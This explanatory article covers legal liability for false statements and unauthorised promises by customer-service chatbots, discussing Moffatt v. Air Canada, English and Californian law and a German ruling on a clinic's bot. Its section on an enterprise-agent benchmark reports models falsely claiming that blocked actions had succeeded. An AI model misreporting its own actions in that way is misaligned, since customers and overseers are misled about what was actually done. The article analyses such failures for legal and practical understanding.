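# Liability for promises and decisions made by customer-facing chatbots

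## What can go wrong when a chatbot speaks for a company?

A customer-service chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what customers type or say. Companies use them to answer questions about their policies, quote prices and deal with returns and complaints. Some replies are wrong, and some grant a customer more than the company meant to give, so someone has to bear the cost. The law firm HSF Kramer's note *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that English law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies under ordinary legal principles.

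Up to four parties may be involved. The customer asks the question. The deployer, such as a shop or an airline, offers the chatbot to its customers. Often a supplier has built or configured the chatbot for the deployer, and a model developer has trained the underlying language model. One company may fill more than one of these roles. Capital One, for example, built its own chatbot, while Kasisto supplied chatbots to JPMorgan Chase and TD Bank, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. By then, all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and about 37% of the US population had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022.

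### How a support bot works

The simplest bots follow a script. The customer picks from a menu or types a message, which the bot searches for keywords, and the bot returns a reply that someone wrote in advance. Scripted bots can be useless, and the CFPB collected complaints from customers who got stuck in loops with them. But a scripted bot can misstate a policy only if someone wrote the script incorrectly or let it go out of date.

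A bot built on a language model composes each reply afresh. The model has learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow which, and it answers by continuing the text in front of it. The deployer controls part of that text. *Customer support agent*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how to build a bot for an invented car insurer. The instructions to the model contain a name and role, a description of the products, example conversations and a short list of rules. One rule is "Don't make promises or enter into agreements it's not authorized to make." The model processes this rule as text, along with the rest of the prompt, so the rule makes an unauthorised promise less likely but does not block one as a spending cap in a payment system would.

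Most companies have too many documents to include in every conversation, so they add retrieval. When a customer asks whether they can still return a coat, the software searches the company's help pages for passages that resemble the question and adds the best matches to the prompt, which the model uses to write its reply. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, which splits help articles and product documentation into pieces, tags each piece by product, language and date, and restricts the search to the latest version. The dates matter because a chatbot that retrieves last year's returns policy will repeat it to the customer.

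A chatbot can take actions if the deployer gives it tools, which are functions in the deployer's own software that run at the model's request. In Anthropic's example, the model collects the car's make, model, year and mileage and the driver's age, and sends them to a quoting function. The function returns a monthly premium, which the model includes in its reply. A shop can connect tools that issue a coupon, place an order or pay a refund in the same way. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that businesses already use such agents to process refunds, though mostly within narrow limits and often with a human who can take over a case from the agent.

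### Why a model states a policy that no document contains

Retrieval greatly reduces invention by giving the model the company's own words, but it doesn't eliminate it, because the tendency to fill gaps comes from how developers train and test models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this tendency to two stages. In the first, a model learns patterns from a large body of text, but some facts follow no pattern. A person's name, for example, gives no clue to their birthday. The paper predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model at this stage will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A shop's returns period is similarly hard to infer, since 14, 30 and 60 days are all plausible.

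The second stage ought to teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models with search and retrieval. If a wrong answer instead lost 4 points, a system that is right with probability *p* could expect *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.8, so below that the system would score better by saying "I don't know".

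In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) products. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 factual questions, three times each. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so the products should have declined to answer them. CustomGPT.ai's product answered in 9 of those 54 trials, OpenAI's in 12 and Google's Gemini in 53, although the OpenAI and Gemini products had been explicitly instructed to rely on the documents and given wording for declining. Across the whole set, all three products were right 97 to 98% of the time when they answered, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference.

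The study used only eighteen questions, and do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, but the gap between Gemini and the other two models is too wide to be due to chance. A more serious limit is that the questions concerned public facts. The answers were often in the models' training data, and 33 of Gemini's 53 answers to the unanswerable questions were correct. A company's private rules may not be in that data at all. Do Rosario and colleagues expect models to invent more answers about such rules, but they did not test this.

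Retrieval can also return the wrong material. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, lists passages that are on topic but do not answer the question, and documents that contradict one another. If a shop's help pages let customers exchange a gift within 60 days and a search about refunds returns that page, the model may well offer 60 days for a refund. In an example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), the retrieved text did not mention a company's fundraising, and the model concluded that there had been none. Citations do not guarantee that an answer is correct either. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers to the ordinary questions came with citations.

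How often a customer support chatbot makes unsupported claims depends on how it is built. Wang and colleagues compared four set-ups on 100 past support conversations and counted a reply as a failure if it contained any factual claim that the retrieved articles did not support. Three ordinary retrieval set-ups failed in 4.8 to 6.2% of replies. LinkedIn's full system, which had stricter instructions to write only from the retrieved articles, failed in under 0.1%. However, a language model graded the replies, and 100 conversations, even with several runs of each, are too few to measure such a low rate precisely. At a 5% failure rate, a shop that handles 10,000 such conversations a month would send about 500 replies containing an unsupported claim. Not all of those claims would be false, and fewer still would cost anyone money.

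### Four events in one £100 return

Suppose a shop sells a coat for £100 and accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asks its chatbot about returning the coat. Four things can go wrong, and the law treats them differently.

The bot may misstate the shop's policy. For example, the customer writes on day 10, and the bot wrongly replies that the shop takes returns for 60 days. If she waits until day 45 and the shop then refuses the coat, she has lost a refund she could have had on day 10.

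A chatbot may make a promise or an offer. Suppose a customer writes on day 40, too late to return a coat, and the bot replies that the shop will pay her £100 if she posts it by Friday. The bot is telling her what the shop will do for her, whatever its general policy. Whether the bot had power to commit the shop is a separate question, which depends on actual authority (power the shop gave the bot) and apparent authority (power the shop led outsiders to believe the bot had).

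The chatbot may also carry out an act, such as calling the refund tool on day 40 and sending the customer £100 from the shop's account. Because she already has the money, the shop must find a legal ground for getting it back, whereas after a false statement or a broken promise the customer must bring the claim.

A chatbot may also wrongly reject a customer's claim. For example, a coat arrives with a broken zip, the customer complains on day 5, and the bot refuses a refund. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives buyers rights over faulty goods, and a mistaken refusal does not take them away. But many customers will believe the refusal and give up, so staff at the company may never learn of the error.

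A chatbot can also claim to have done something it hasn't. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 41 office tasks in a simulated company, with three runs of each task per model. The test software blocked every change the models attempted, and in most tasks it returned an error message saying so. In one task, an employee asked for a note on a patient's support ticket and a message telling the clinic that the record was up to date. The software refused the note, so the model should have told the clinic that it had not been added. The models made false claims about an action or a record in 290 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer. Every task contained a deliberate trap, and the agents worked for employees rather than customers, so this figure can't be used to predict how a shop's bot will behave. The results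 do show that a model can report success immediately after an explicit refusal.

A customer of the shop could therefore read that £100 is on its way when no payment exists. The CFPB published a similar complaint from a bank customer. A chat service had twice promised the customer a credit within 48 hours, but nobody had opened the dispute that the credit depended on. It is unclear from the complaint whether people or software wrote the messages. The difference mattered little to the customer, and in law the episode is a false statement or a broken promise either way, because the credit was never paid.

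### Offers, false statements and the money that follows

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. An offer is a proposal definite enough that a "yes" from the other side completes the agreement, and acceptance is that "yes", in words or by conduct. English and American law generally also require that each side give something in exchange (consideration) and that both intend to be bound. In the day-40 example, the customer would give up the coat in return for the £100.

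Much of what a business tells the public is an invitation to deal (English lawyers say "invitation to treat"), which asks customers to make offers and is not itself an offer. An English court held in 1960 that a knife displayed with a price ticket in a shop window was only an invitation. The customer makes the offer at the till, and the shop may turn it down. Wording can change the result. In 1957 the Supreme Court of Minnesota found a binding offer in a newspaper advertisement for a fur stole at one dollar, first come, first served, because the terms were clear and left nothing to negotiate. A chatbot's messages can be invitations or offers, since it may recite a price list to one customer and tell the next that a particular coat is hers for £80.

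A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to act. It is negligent when the speaker did not take reasonable care to ensure it was true. The claimant must have reasonably relied on the statement, so a customer who knew the limit was 30 days cannot complain that the bot told her 60. Unlike a promise such as "we will refund you on Friday", which is kept or broken later, a statement such as "We accept returns for 60 days" is already true or false when the customer reads it. A single message is often both a statement of fact and a promise, and a claimant may argue both.

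The choice between them affects the sum. Reliance damages put the customer back where she was before the statement, and expectation damages put her where she would be if the promise had been good. Courts generally use the first measure for negligent misrepresentation and the second for breach of contract. Suppose that on day 40 the bot wrongly tells her to post the coat back for £100. She spends £8 on postage, and the shop refuses to pay and returns the coat, which would now fetch £60 second-hand. Her reliance loss is £8, because before the bot's message she had a coat and no right to a refund. Her expectation loss is £40, the £100 promised less the £60 coat she still has. (The postage does not come on top, as she would have paid it even if the shop had kept its word.)

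Reliance damages can depend heavily on what the customer would have done if the bot had answered correctly. The customer who asked on day 10 trusted the 60-day answer and posted the coat on day 45. If she can show that she would have sent it in time with the right answer, the false statement cost her a £100 refund and left her with a £60 coat. Reliance damages then also come to £40, closing the gap.

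### How much a ruling counts

Decisions about chatbots come from courts and tribunals with very different levels of authority. In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for false information on its website, as New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* reports. Small-claims tribunals settle disputes over modest sums, often between parties without lawyers, and their decisions bind only those parties. Another court may adopt the tribunal's reasoning if it finds it persuasive, but doesn't have to.

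An appeal court's ruling has a wider effect. In common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, the courts below that appeal court must follow its ruling on the same point of law, and courts elsewhere may treat it as a serious argument. Germany and China have no such general rule, but lower courts there have strong practical reasons to follow the courts that can overturn their decisions.

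In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even when another firm designed or supplied it. This guidance is the regulator's reading of the law, and a court could disagree. A business would be unwise to count on that, since the CMA can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law. Statements from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that sets out how English law applies to new technology, carry less force than the CMA's guidance. A judge may find them useful, but the Taskforce can't decide cases or impose fines. It discusses negligent misrepresentation as one route to liability for a chatbot's false answers, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

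## Must a company compensate a customer misled by its chatbot?

In Canada and England, a company generally has to compensate a customer who lost money by reasonably relying on its chatbot's false answer, if the company took too little care to make the chatbot accurate. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied this rule in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The sum was small and the airline argued its case badly, which limits how much the decision can guide other courts.

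### The 90-day refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The bot replied that customers who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced rate with a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the airline's site. According to that page, the airline did not accept requests once the trip was over.

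Moffatt bought a one-way ticket to Toronto that day for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). An Air Canada employee had said by phone on 11 November that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it afterwards.

Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023, after many emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the bot's answer. An employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline still refused the refund, and Moffatt claimed $880.

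The tribunal handles small claims under $5,000, among other disputes, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025). One member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case from the documents, without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Parties there generally may not use lawyers, as the legal scholar Paul Daly (2024) noted in the email discussion *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. The lack of lawyers may explain why neither side developed its arguments far.

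### How the tribunal found negligence

Moffatt never used the words "negligent misrepresentation", but Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation because Moffatt said they had relied on the bot. Rivers took the five elements of the claim from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a service provider dealing with a consumer |
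| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | It was, since the airline did not allow claims after travel |
| Air Canada made it negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the bot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | A customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

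The finding of negligence has the weakest support. Rivers noted that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the bot, or why they should check one part of the site against another. Those are good reasons to think Moffatt was entitled to believe the bot, but they have little to do with whether the airline was careless in building, testing or updating it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about that. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman suggests the airline could have explained how it trained and tested the bot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent.

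Air Canada's bot was probably not built on a language model. A spokesperson told the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine that the airline had developed it before generative AI became available (*Proving AI's misrepresentations*). If the bot followed a script, someone wrote the 90-day sentence or failed to correct it, and a tribunal could easily call that careless. A language model can produce such a sentence even if nobody wrote it and the correct policy is in its prompt. *Moffatt* does not settle whether a company is negligent in that case.

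Customers may also find it harder to prove reliance on a newer bot. Sookman asked in the same article whether a customer can reasonably rely on an AI system when people know that such systems make mistakes. The answer depends largely on what the company has told customers to expect. In English law, the scope of the duty would depend largely on what the provider says its chatbot can do, according to *Chatbots duty of care* in the barristers' magazine Counsel. A shop that invites customers to "ask our assistant about returns" would struggle to argue that they were unreasonable to rely on its answers about returns.

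### The "separate legal entity" argument and the missing tariff

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that "in effect" the airline was treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity wording is Rivers's paraphrase, though many later accounts present it as the airline's own. The argument Rivers recorded was broader, because it would also excuse a company for what its human staff tell customers, for which employers are normally liable. Rivers answered that the bot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

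In the email discussion with Daly, Barry Allan of the University of Otago wondered whether Air Canada had borrowed its argument from defamation law, where some courts have held that Google is not responsible for search results that appear without human intervention. Unlike a search engine, which mostly displays other people's words, Air Canada's bot was describing the airline's own refund policy.

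Air Canada would still have been liable if its chatbot had been a separate legal person, as the English barrister Matthew Hoyle pointed out in an exchange with the legal scholar Jack Enman-Beech (2024), also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. The airline had put the bot on its website to answer customers' questions, just as it might have put a human agent on a live chat. Courts had also treated simpler programs similarly. Sookman quotes an earlier British Columbia judgment: "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question."

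Air Canada's other defence relied on its tariff, which sets out its conditions of carriage. The airline described what the tariff said but did not give the tribunal the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. He did not decide whether the terms would have defeated the claim. Enman-Beech says rule 110D of the tariff conflicted with the bot's answer, and suggests that the rule might not have bound Moffatt. Under *Tilden Rent-A-Car v. Clendenning*, a Canadian car rental case, a company may be unable to enforce harsh or unexpected fine print that it did not reasonably bring to the customer's attention. If Air Canada had produced its terms, or had put a clear disclaimer beside the chatbot, the tribunal would at least have had to consider whether they bound Moffatt.

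### What the $650.88 was for

Moffatt arrived at about $880 by subtracting two $380 fares from the price paid. Rivers held that the $380 did not include taxes and airport charges, which Moffatt would have paid in any case. With those added, he calculated that both flights would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate. He subtracted this from the price paid, which he took as $1,630.36, to get $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the order to $812.02. Rivers did not deduct a $200 coupon that Air Canada had offered, because there was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

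The calculation contains two $10 errors, both of which reduced Moffatt's award. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, $10 more than the total in the decision. The reduced outbound flight should have cost $464.23 ($380 plus $62.12 in charges and $22.11 in tax), but the decision gives $474.23. With both errors corrected, the award would have been $670.88.

It is less clear what loss the award compensated. Rivers stated the reliance measure, which would put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. But he awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what they would have paid if the chatbot's answer had been true, which is how one would calculate expectation damages.

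The finding that Moffatt would not have flown at full fare makes the award harder to explain. Given a correct answer, Moffatt might have stayed home and kept the whole $1,630.36. But Moffatt did take the trip, so its value has to be subtracted from that amount. Rivers used the bereavement fare as the trip's market value, but that fare is a concession for a small group of passengers. Other people buying last-minute seats presumably paid about the full fare, and by that standard the trip was worth what Moffatt paid and Moffatt lost nothing. The trip could instead be valued by what it was worth to Moffatt, who would have paid $979.48 for it but not $1,630.36. Its value is then between those two amounts, and the loss is between zero and $650.88.

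The award fits the reliance measure if a correct answer would have led Moffatt to apply before flying. Moffatt would then have travelled at the reduced fare, so the false answer cost exactly the difference. Enman-Beech describes the loss as the result of buying the tickets without first applying for the discount. It is plausible that Moffatt would have applied first, since Moffatt asked about the discount by telephone on the day of the first booking, but Rivers did not make this finding.

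He also did not discuss the timing of the application. Moffatt applied on 17 November, the day before the flight home. If the airline only required customers to apply before they travelled, the application may have been in time for the ticket home, which accounts for $340.13 of the award. This is uncertain because the decision quotes only part of the airline's policy.

Krish Maharaj argues in *Callow in More Ways Than One* that the Supreme Court of Canada has also confused the two measures, awarding "contract damages" without following the contract measure. The choice of measure can decide the result of a similar claim against a company. A customer who would have flown at any price has no reliance loss, but would still receive $650.88 under the expectation measure.

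### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

No English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). The fullest attempt at an answer is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published on 7 July 2026. Tom Whittaker, one of the experts consulted on the draft, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it covers harm nobody caused deliberately but not the formation of contracts by AI. He also notes that courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

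The Taskforce first concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, pay for another person's wrong, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An AI system is not a person in law, so it can't commit the wrong. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. But if a false answer came straight from a chatbot, the customer has to attribute the statement to the company itself.

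According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a company may be connected to a statement because it made the statement, someone made it on the company's behalf, or the company adopted it. A court is likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the bot, expressly or by implication, as speaking with its authority. Slaughter and May explain that a business may imply that it has authorised the information and facilities on its website, including a chatbot. On this approach, Air Canada would have been responsible for what its bot said about refunds. Adoption could matter where the bot's authority is less clear. For example, a customer might forward the bot's answer to a shop, and an employee might reply that it is correct.

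The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as making a statement to the shop's customers. The Taskforce also considers a company less likely to be treated as the maker of a statement if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says that it has not reviewed it, though the company may still imply something about how well the tool was developed and tested. This exception suits a general writing assistant better than a shop's own bot, because a shop knows its returns policy and customers ask the bot to get the shop's answer.

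Even if the chatbot's statement counts as the company's, a customer suing in negligence still has to prove that the company was careless. The Taskforce would look for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment, not in the false answer itself. In the earlier coat shop example, relevant evidence might include whether anyone removed last year's returns policy from the search index and whether anyone tested the bot with questions about deadlines before customers used it.

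A court could also reduce the damages if the customer was partly at fault. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's example of a driver whose AI system suggests a route over soft, tidal sands. If the driver knows of the danger and goes anyway, a court should reduce the damages for recovering the stuck vehicle. Air Canada might have argued that Moffatt should have followed the link, but Moffatt did not know the bot was wrong. The Taskforce also thinks consumers are less likely than businesses to be found at fault.

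Deceit is a separate claim that is harder to prove, because a person must have known that the statement was false or been reckless about its truth. Enman-Beech asked whether Air Canada's refusal to stand behind its bot implied that the airline did not believe what the bot said. That inference seems weak on the facts of *Moffatt*. But the airline knew about the mistake by February 2023. If it had left the answer unchanged, the next customer would have had a much stronger case that the airline was careless, and perhaps reckless.

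### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars the kind of argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. It became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, adding section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under that section, if a plaintiff alleges that AI caused a harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

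The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with such an argument. It gave *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt, relying on a BBC article that presents the phrase "separate legal entity" as the airline's own words.

The bar is narrow, because the same section lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and show that someone else was at fault. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claim, as the Judiciary Committee pointed out. If a Californian shop's bot wrongly states a 60-day returns period, the shop can't defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously. It can still try to show that it had tested the bot properly, that the customer already knew the real limit, or that its supplier had loaded the wrong policy.

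The forbidden and permitted arguments may be hard to tell apart. A shop that says "the model did this by itself" has raised the forbidden defence, but a shop that says "nobody could have foreseen that the model would do this" is arguing about foreseeability, which is permitted. Both would call the same engineer to testify that language models are unpredictable. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill partly because they feared that courts would exclude such evidence altogether. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). The permitted argument may not help much in a case about an invented policy, because developers and deployers have known for years that language models invent things.

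### Reasonable care or strict liability?

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for a loss even if it took every reasonable precaution. Neither *Moffatt* nor the Taskforce's statement adopts this standard for false answers. According to Enyo Law's summary, the Taskforce's general position is that a loss that is nobody's fault stays with the person who suffered it, unless a contract provides otherwise. English law imposes strict liability for defective products, but only for death, injury or damage to private property, and the Taskforce thinks this covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. This liability does not cover a customer who loses a refund because of a chatbot on a website.

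In practice, *Moffatt* came close to strict liability. Rivers stated the duty as one of reasonable care, but found negligence after the bot gave a false answer and Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken care in building or checking the bot. A company with good test records could still ask another tribunal to decide differently. Some lawyers go too far by reading the decision as if care no longer mattered. *Can statements by client facing AI Chatbots bind their owners*, by Gardiner Roberts, says that companies operating chatbots "are held liable for any statements made".

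If courts apply the reasonable-care standard literally, a customer may be worse off with a chatbot than with a human clerk. Suppose a well-trained clerk misreads the shop's policy and tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat. The clerk was careless, so the shop is vicariously liable however good its training was. If a well-tested bot gives the same answer, there is no careless clerk, and the customer could lose because she has to prove that someone at the shop designed, tested or deployed the bot badly. The CMA's guidance avoids this gap by treating an AI agent like an employee, but it covers consumer law, not negligence.

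There is a good argument for strict liability, which would make the company pay regardless of fault. Suppose a shop's bot handles 10,000 conversations about returns a month and misstates the policy in one in 1,000, and each false answer costs a customer £40. Strict liability would cost the shop £400 a month. The shop can measure that cost, reduce it by improving the bot, and weigh it against what it saves on staff. Without strict liability, ten customers a month would lose £40 each, and few would find it worth suing. Pinsent Masons interpreted *Moffatt* similarly, saying that the tribunal thought Air Canada was better placed than a customer to ensure that the bot was accurate.

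The argument against strict liability is that it could discourage companies from offering useful bots. A company might withdraw a bot that is right 999 times in 1,000, or make it refuse most questions, and customers would then wait longer for human staff who also make mistakes. This objection is stronger when the potential losses are large, as they might be with a bank's chatbot, than when a shop risks £400 a month.

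Courts could bring the two standards closer together without abandoning reasonable care. A company knows its returns period and can have the software insert it from a fixed record instead of letting a model generate it. A company that didn't do this would struggle to show it had been careful, and so may one that kept poor records. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour when the defendant's failure to keep information has made the cause of a loss uncertain. The defence of reasonable care is therefore most likely to succeed where the customer's question was unusual and the company can prove that it tested the chatbot thoroughly.

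Some English claims shift the burden of proof to the company or do not depend on carelessness. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a company whose false statement leads someone to contract with it must prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Where consumer rules already give the customer redress for the same conduct, they replace this claim for damages. Hoyle also points to section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which can turn what a trader tells a consumer about a service into a term of the contract if the consumer took it into account when deciding to buy. In England, a customer in Moffatt's position who bought a ticket because of the 90-day promise could then claim for breach of contract, however carefully the airline had tested its bot. The coat buyer could not use section 50 because it applies only to services.

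## When does a false chatbot answer break consumer law?

In the European Union and Britain, a company breaks consumer law when its chatbot tells customers something false that is likely to change an average customer's decision about buying, paying or using a right. Nobody needs to have lost money, and a court can usually order the company to stop even if it took care to avoid errors. The most detailed ruling on this came in May 2026 from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, in a case about a beauty clinic whose chatbot had falsely said its two directors held medical titles.

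### How this differs from a claim for damages

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the passenger had to show that relying on the chatbot caused a loss. A claim about an unfair commercial practice depends instead on how the answer would probably affect an average customer. If a coat shop's bot gives the returns period as 60 days instead of 30, a customer who sends the coat back on day 10 has lost nothing and can't claim damages. But the answer can still be an unfair practice, because other shoppers might buy the coat for the longer returns period or put off returning it. A consumer association could ask the bot the question itself, save a screenshot and go to court without finding a customer who had believed the answer.

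The usual remedy is an order not to repeat the statement, backed by a penalty for disobeying the order. Some regulators can also impose fines. Individual customers often have to meet stricter conditions to get compensation. Under Germany's Unfair Competition Act, for example, consumers can claim damages only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, but a court can order the company to stop whether or not it was at fault.

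A single wrong answer to one customer may break consumer law. UPC, a Hungarian cable company, gave a subscriber the wrong end date for a billing period. He timed his cancellation by that date and paid for service he no longer wanted. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this single mistake was a misleading commercial practice, even though UPC had not intended it, the sum was small and the subscriber could have found the right date himself. A support chatbot that gives the wrong returns deadline makes much the same mistake, although the UPC case did not involve a chatbot.

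Small losses are a good reason for such a rule, because hardly anyone sues over them. Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) describes a Swiss father who asked the chatbot of the mobile operator GoMo about roaming charges before his daughter went to France. The bot told him that her plan included up to three gigabytes of data. She used much less but still received a bill for 44 francs. GoMo offered to waive it only if she moved to a plan that cost five francs more. Its parent company, Salt, refunded the money after a consumer programme on Swiss radio took up the case. The bot had confused two pieces of information, so it could have told other customers the same thing. An order against the statement would help any such customers, unlike a refund to one family.

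### The clinic's chatbot and the three false titles

Aesthetify GmbH, a company in Recklinghausen, sells minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Both are doctors, but neither has completed the further training and examination required to become a *Facharzt* (specialist). The company's website advertised the specialist qualifications of some other doctors on its staff but never claimed any for the directors.

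On 3 April 2025 a user asked the site's chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said they were. The user then asked which specialist title they held, and the bot called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. Finally, the user asked whether they were specialists, and the bot said they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. The last two titles do not exist in Germany. All three replies ended with an offer to book an appointment.

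A week later the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sent Aesthetify a warning letter. It asked the company to pay €260 in costs and sign a promise not to repeat the claims, with a penalty for breaking it. Aesthetify switched the bot off at once. Before putting it back online, the company had an instruction added to the prompt so that the model would answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt*, and a filter added to remove that word from the bot's replies. The company admitted that the answers were wrong and called them a "regrettable technical oversight", but it neither signed nor paid, so the association sued.

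### Why the answers counted as the company's own conduct

German law forbids misleading commercial acts, including false statements about a trader's qualifications. Aesthetify's main defence was that it had not acted, because the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities and no human had decided what any particular answer would be. The company added that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the mistake.

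The judges replied that a company's conduct includes its use of technical means. They relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that generates contracts. Users entered their details and received a finished document without any employee's involvement, but the Federal Court treated producing the document as an act of the company behind the software. The Hamm judges applied the same reasoning to the chatbot. Although Aesthetify had not chosen each answer, it had decided to put the bot on its website in that form.

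The comparison has an obvious weakness, which the court acknowledged. The contract generator assembled passages that people had written in advance, so someone had approved every sentence it could produce, but nobody had approved the chatbot's statement that Rick and Nick were specialists. The judges thought this made no difference, because both programs handled the user's request without human help. That reasoning is persuasive about who acted but would be less persuasive about fault, because a publisher can proofread a stock of contract clauses, while a clinic can't read its bot's answers before the bot writes them.

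The court also had to establish that Aesthetify had enough control over the bot. After the warning letter, the company had easily stopped the false answers with the new instruction and the keyword filter. From this, the judges concluded that it had had a decisive influence on how the bot communicated with customers all along. The law firm Härting concludes more generally that an AI system's output counts as the conduct of the company using it as long as that company can sufficiently influence how the system operates.

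The repair showed only that Aesthetify could block one false claim once somebody had pointed it out, which is much easier than predicting every false claim a language model might make. The filter was also crude. It removed the word *Facharzt* from all replies, so the bot could presumably no longer tell patients about the real specialists on the staff. But the court had to decide only whether the bot was the company's instrument, and control over the system as a whole is enough for that. Almost every deployer would meet this test, since even a company that cannot edit its supplier's bot can take it off its website.

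### Supplier, source data and sceptical customers

Aesthetify said that an outside firm, Curia Consulting GmbH, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only the clinic's own web pages and frequently asked questions, which contained no false claims about the directors. The court did not need to decide whether this account was accurate. Under the Unfair Competition Act, a business is responsible for breaches by the firms it commissions. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) summarises the ruling as holding that the company would be responsible even if the bot had been programmed exclusively with correct data.

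The company also argued that it had no duty to prevent the answers because it could not have foreseen them. The judges held that foreseeability did not matter, because the chatbot was not a third party and Aesthetify had committed the breach itself. German competition law limits a company's duty to what is possible and reasonable when someone else commits the breach, as when a seller on an online marketplace misleads buyers.

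The Hamm judges also explained why the company would have lost under the more lenient test, in case a higher court disagrees with them. People considering cosmetic treatment obviously care whether the doctor is a specialist, particularly after years of news reports about botched procedures. Aesthetify knew this, because it advertised the qualifications of its other doctors. The law also sets especially strict standards for health care businesses. A conscientious company would therefore have expected customers to ask about specialist qualifications and realised that the bot might give a false answer. The company later fixed the bot easily, so it could reasonably have done so before launch.

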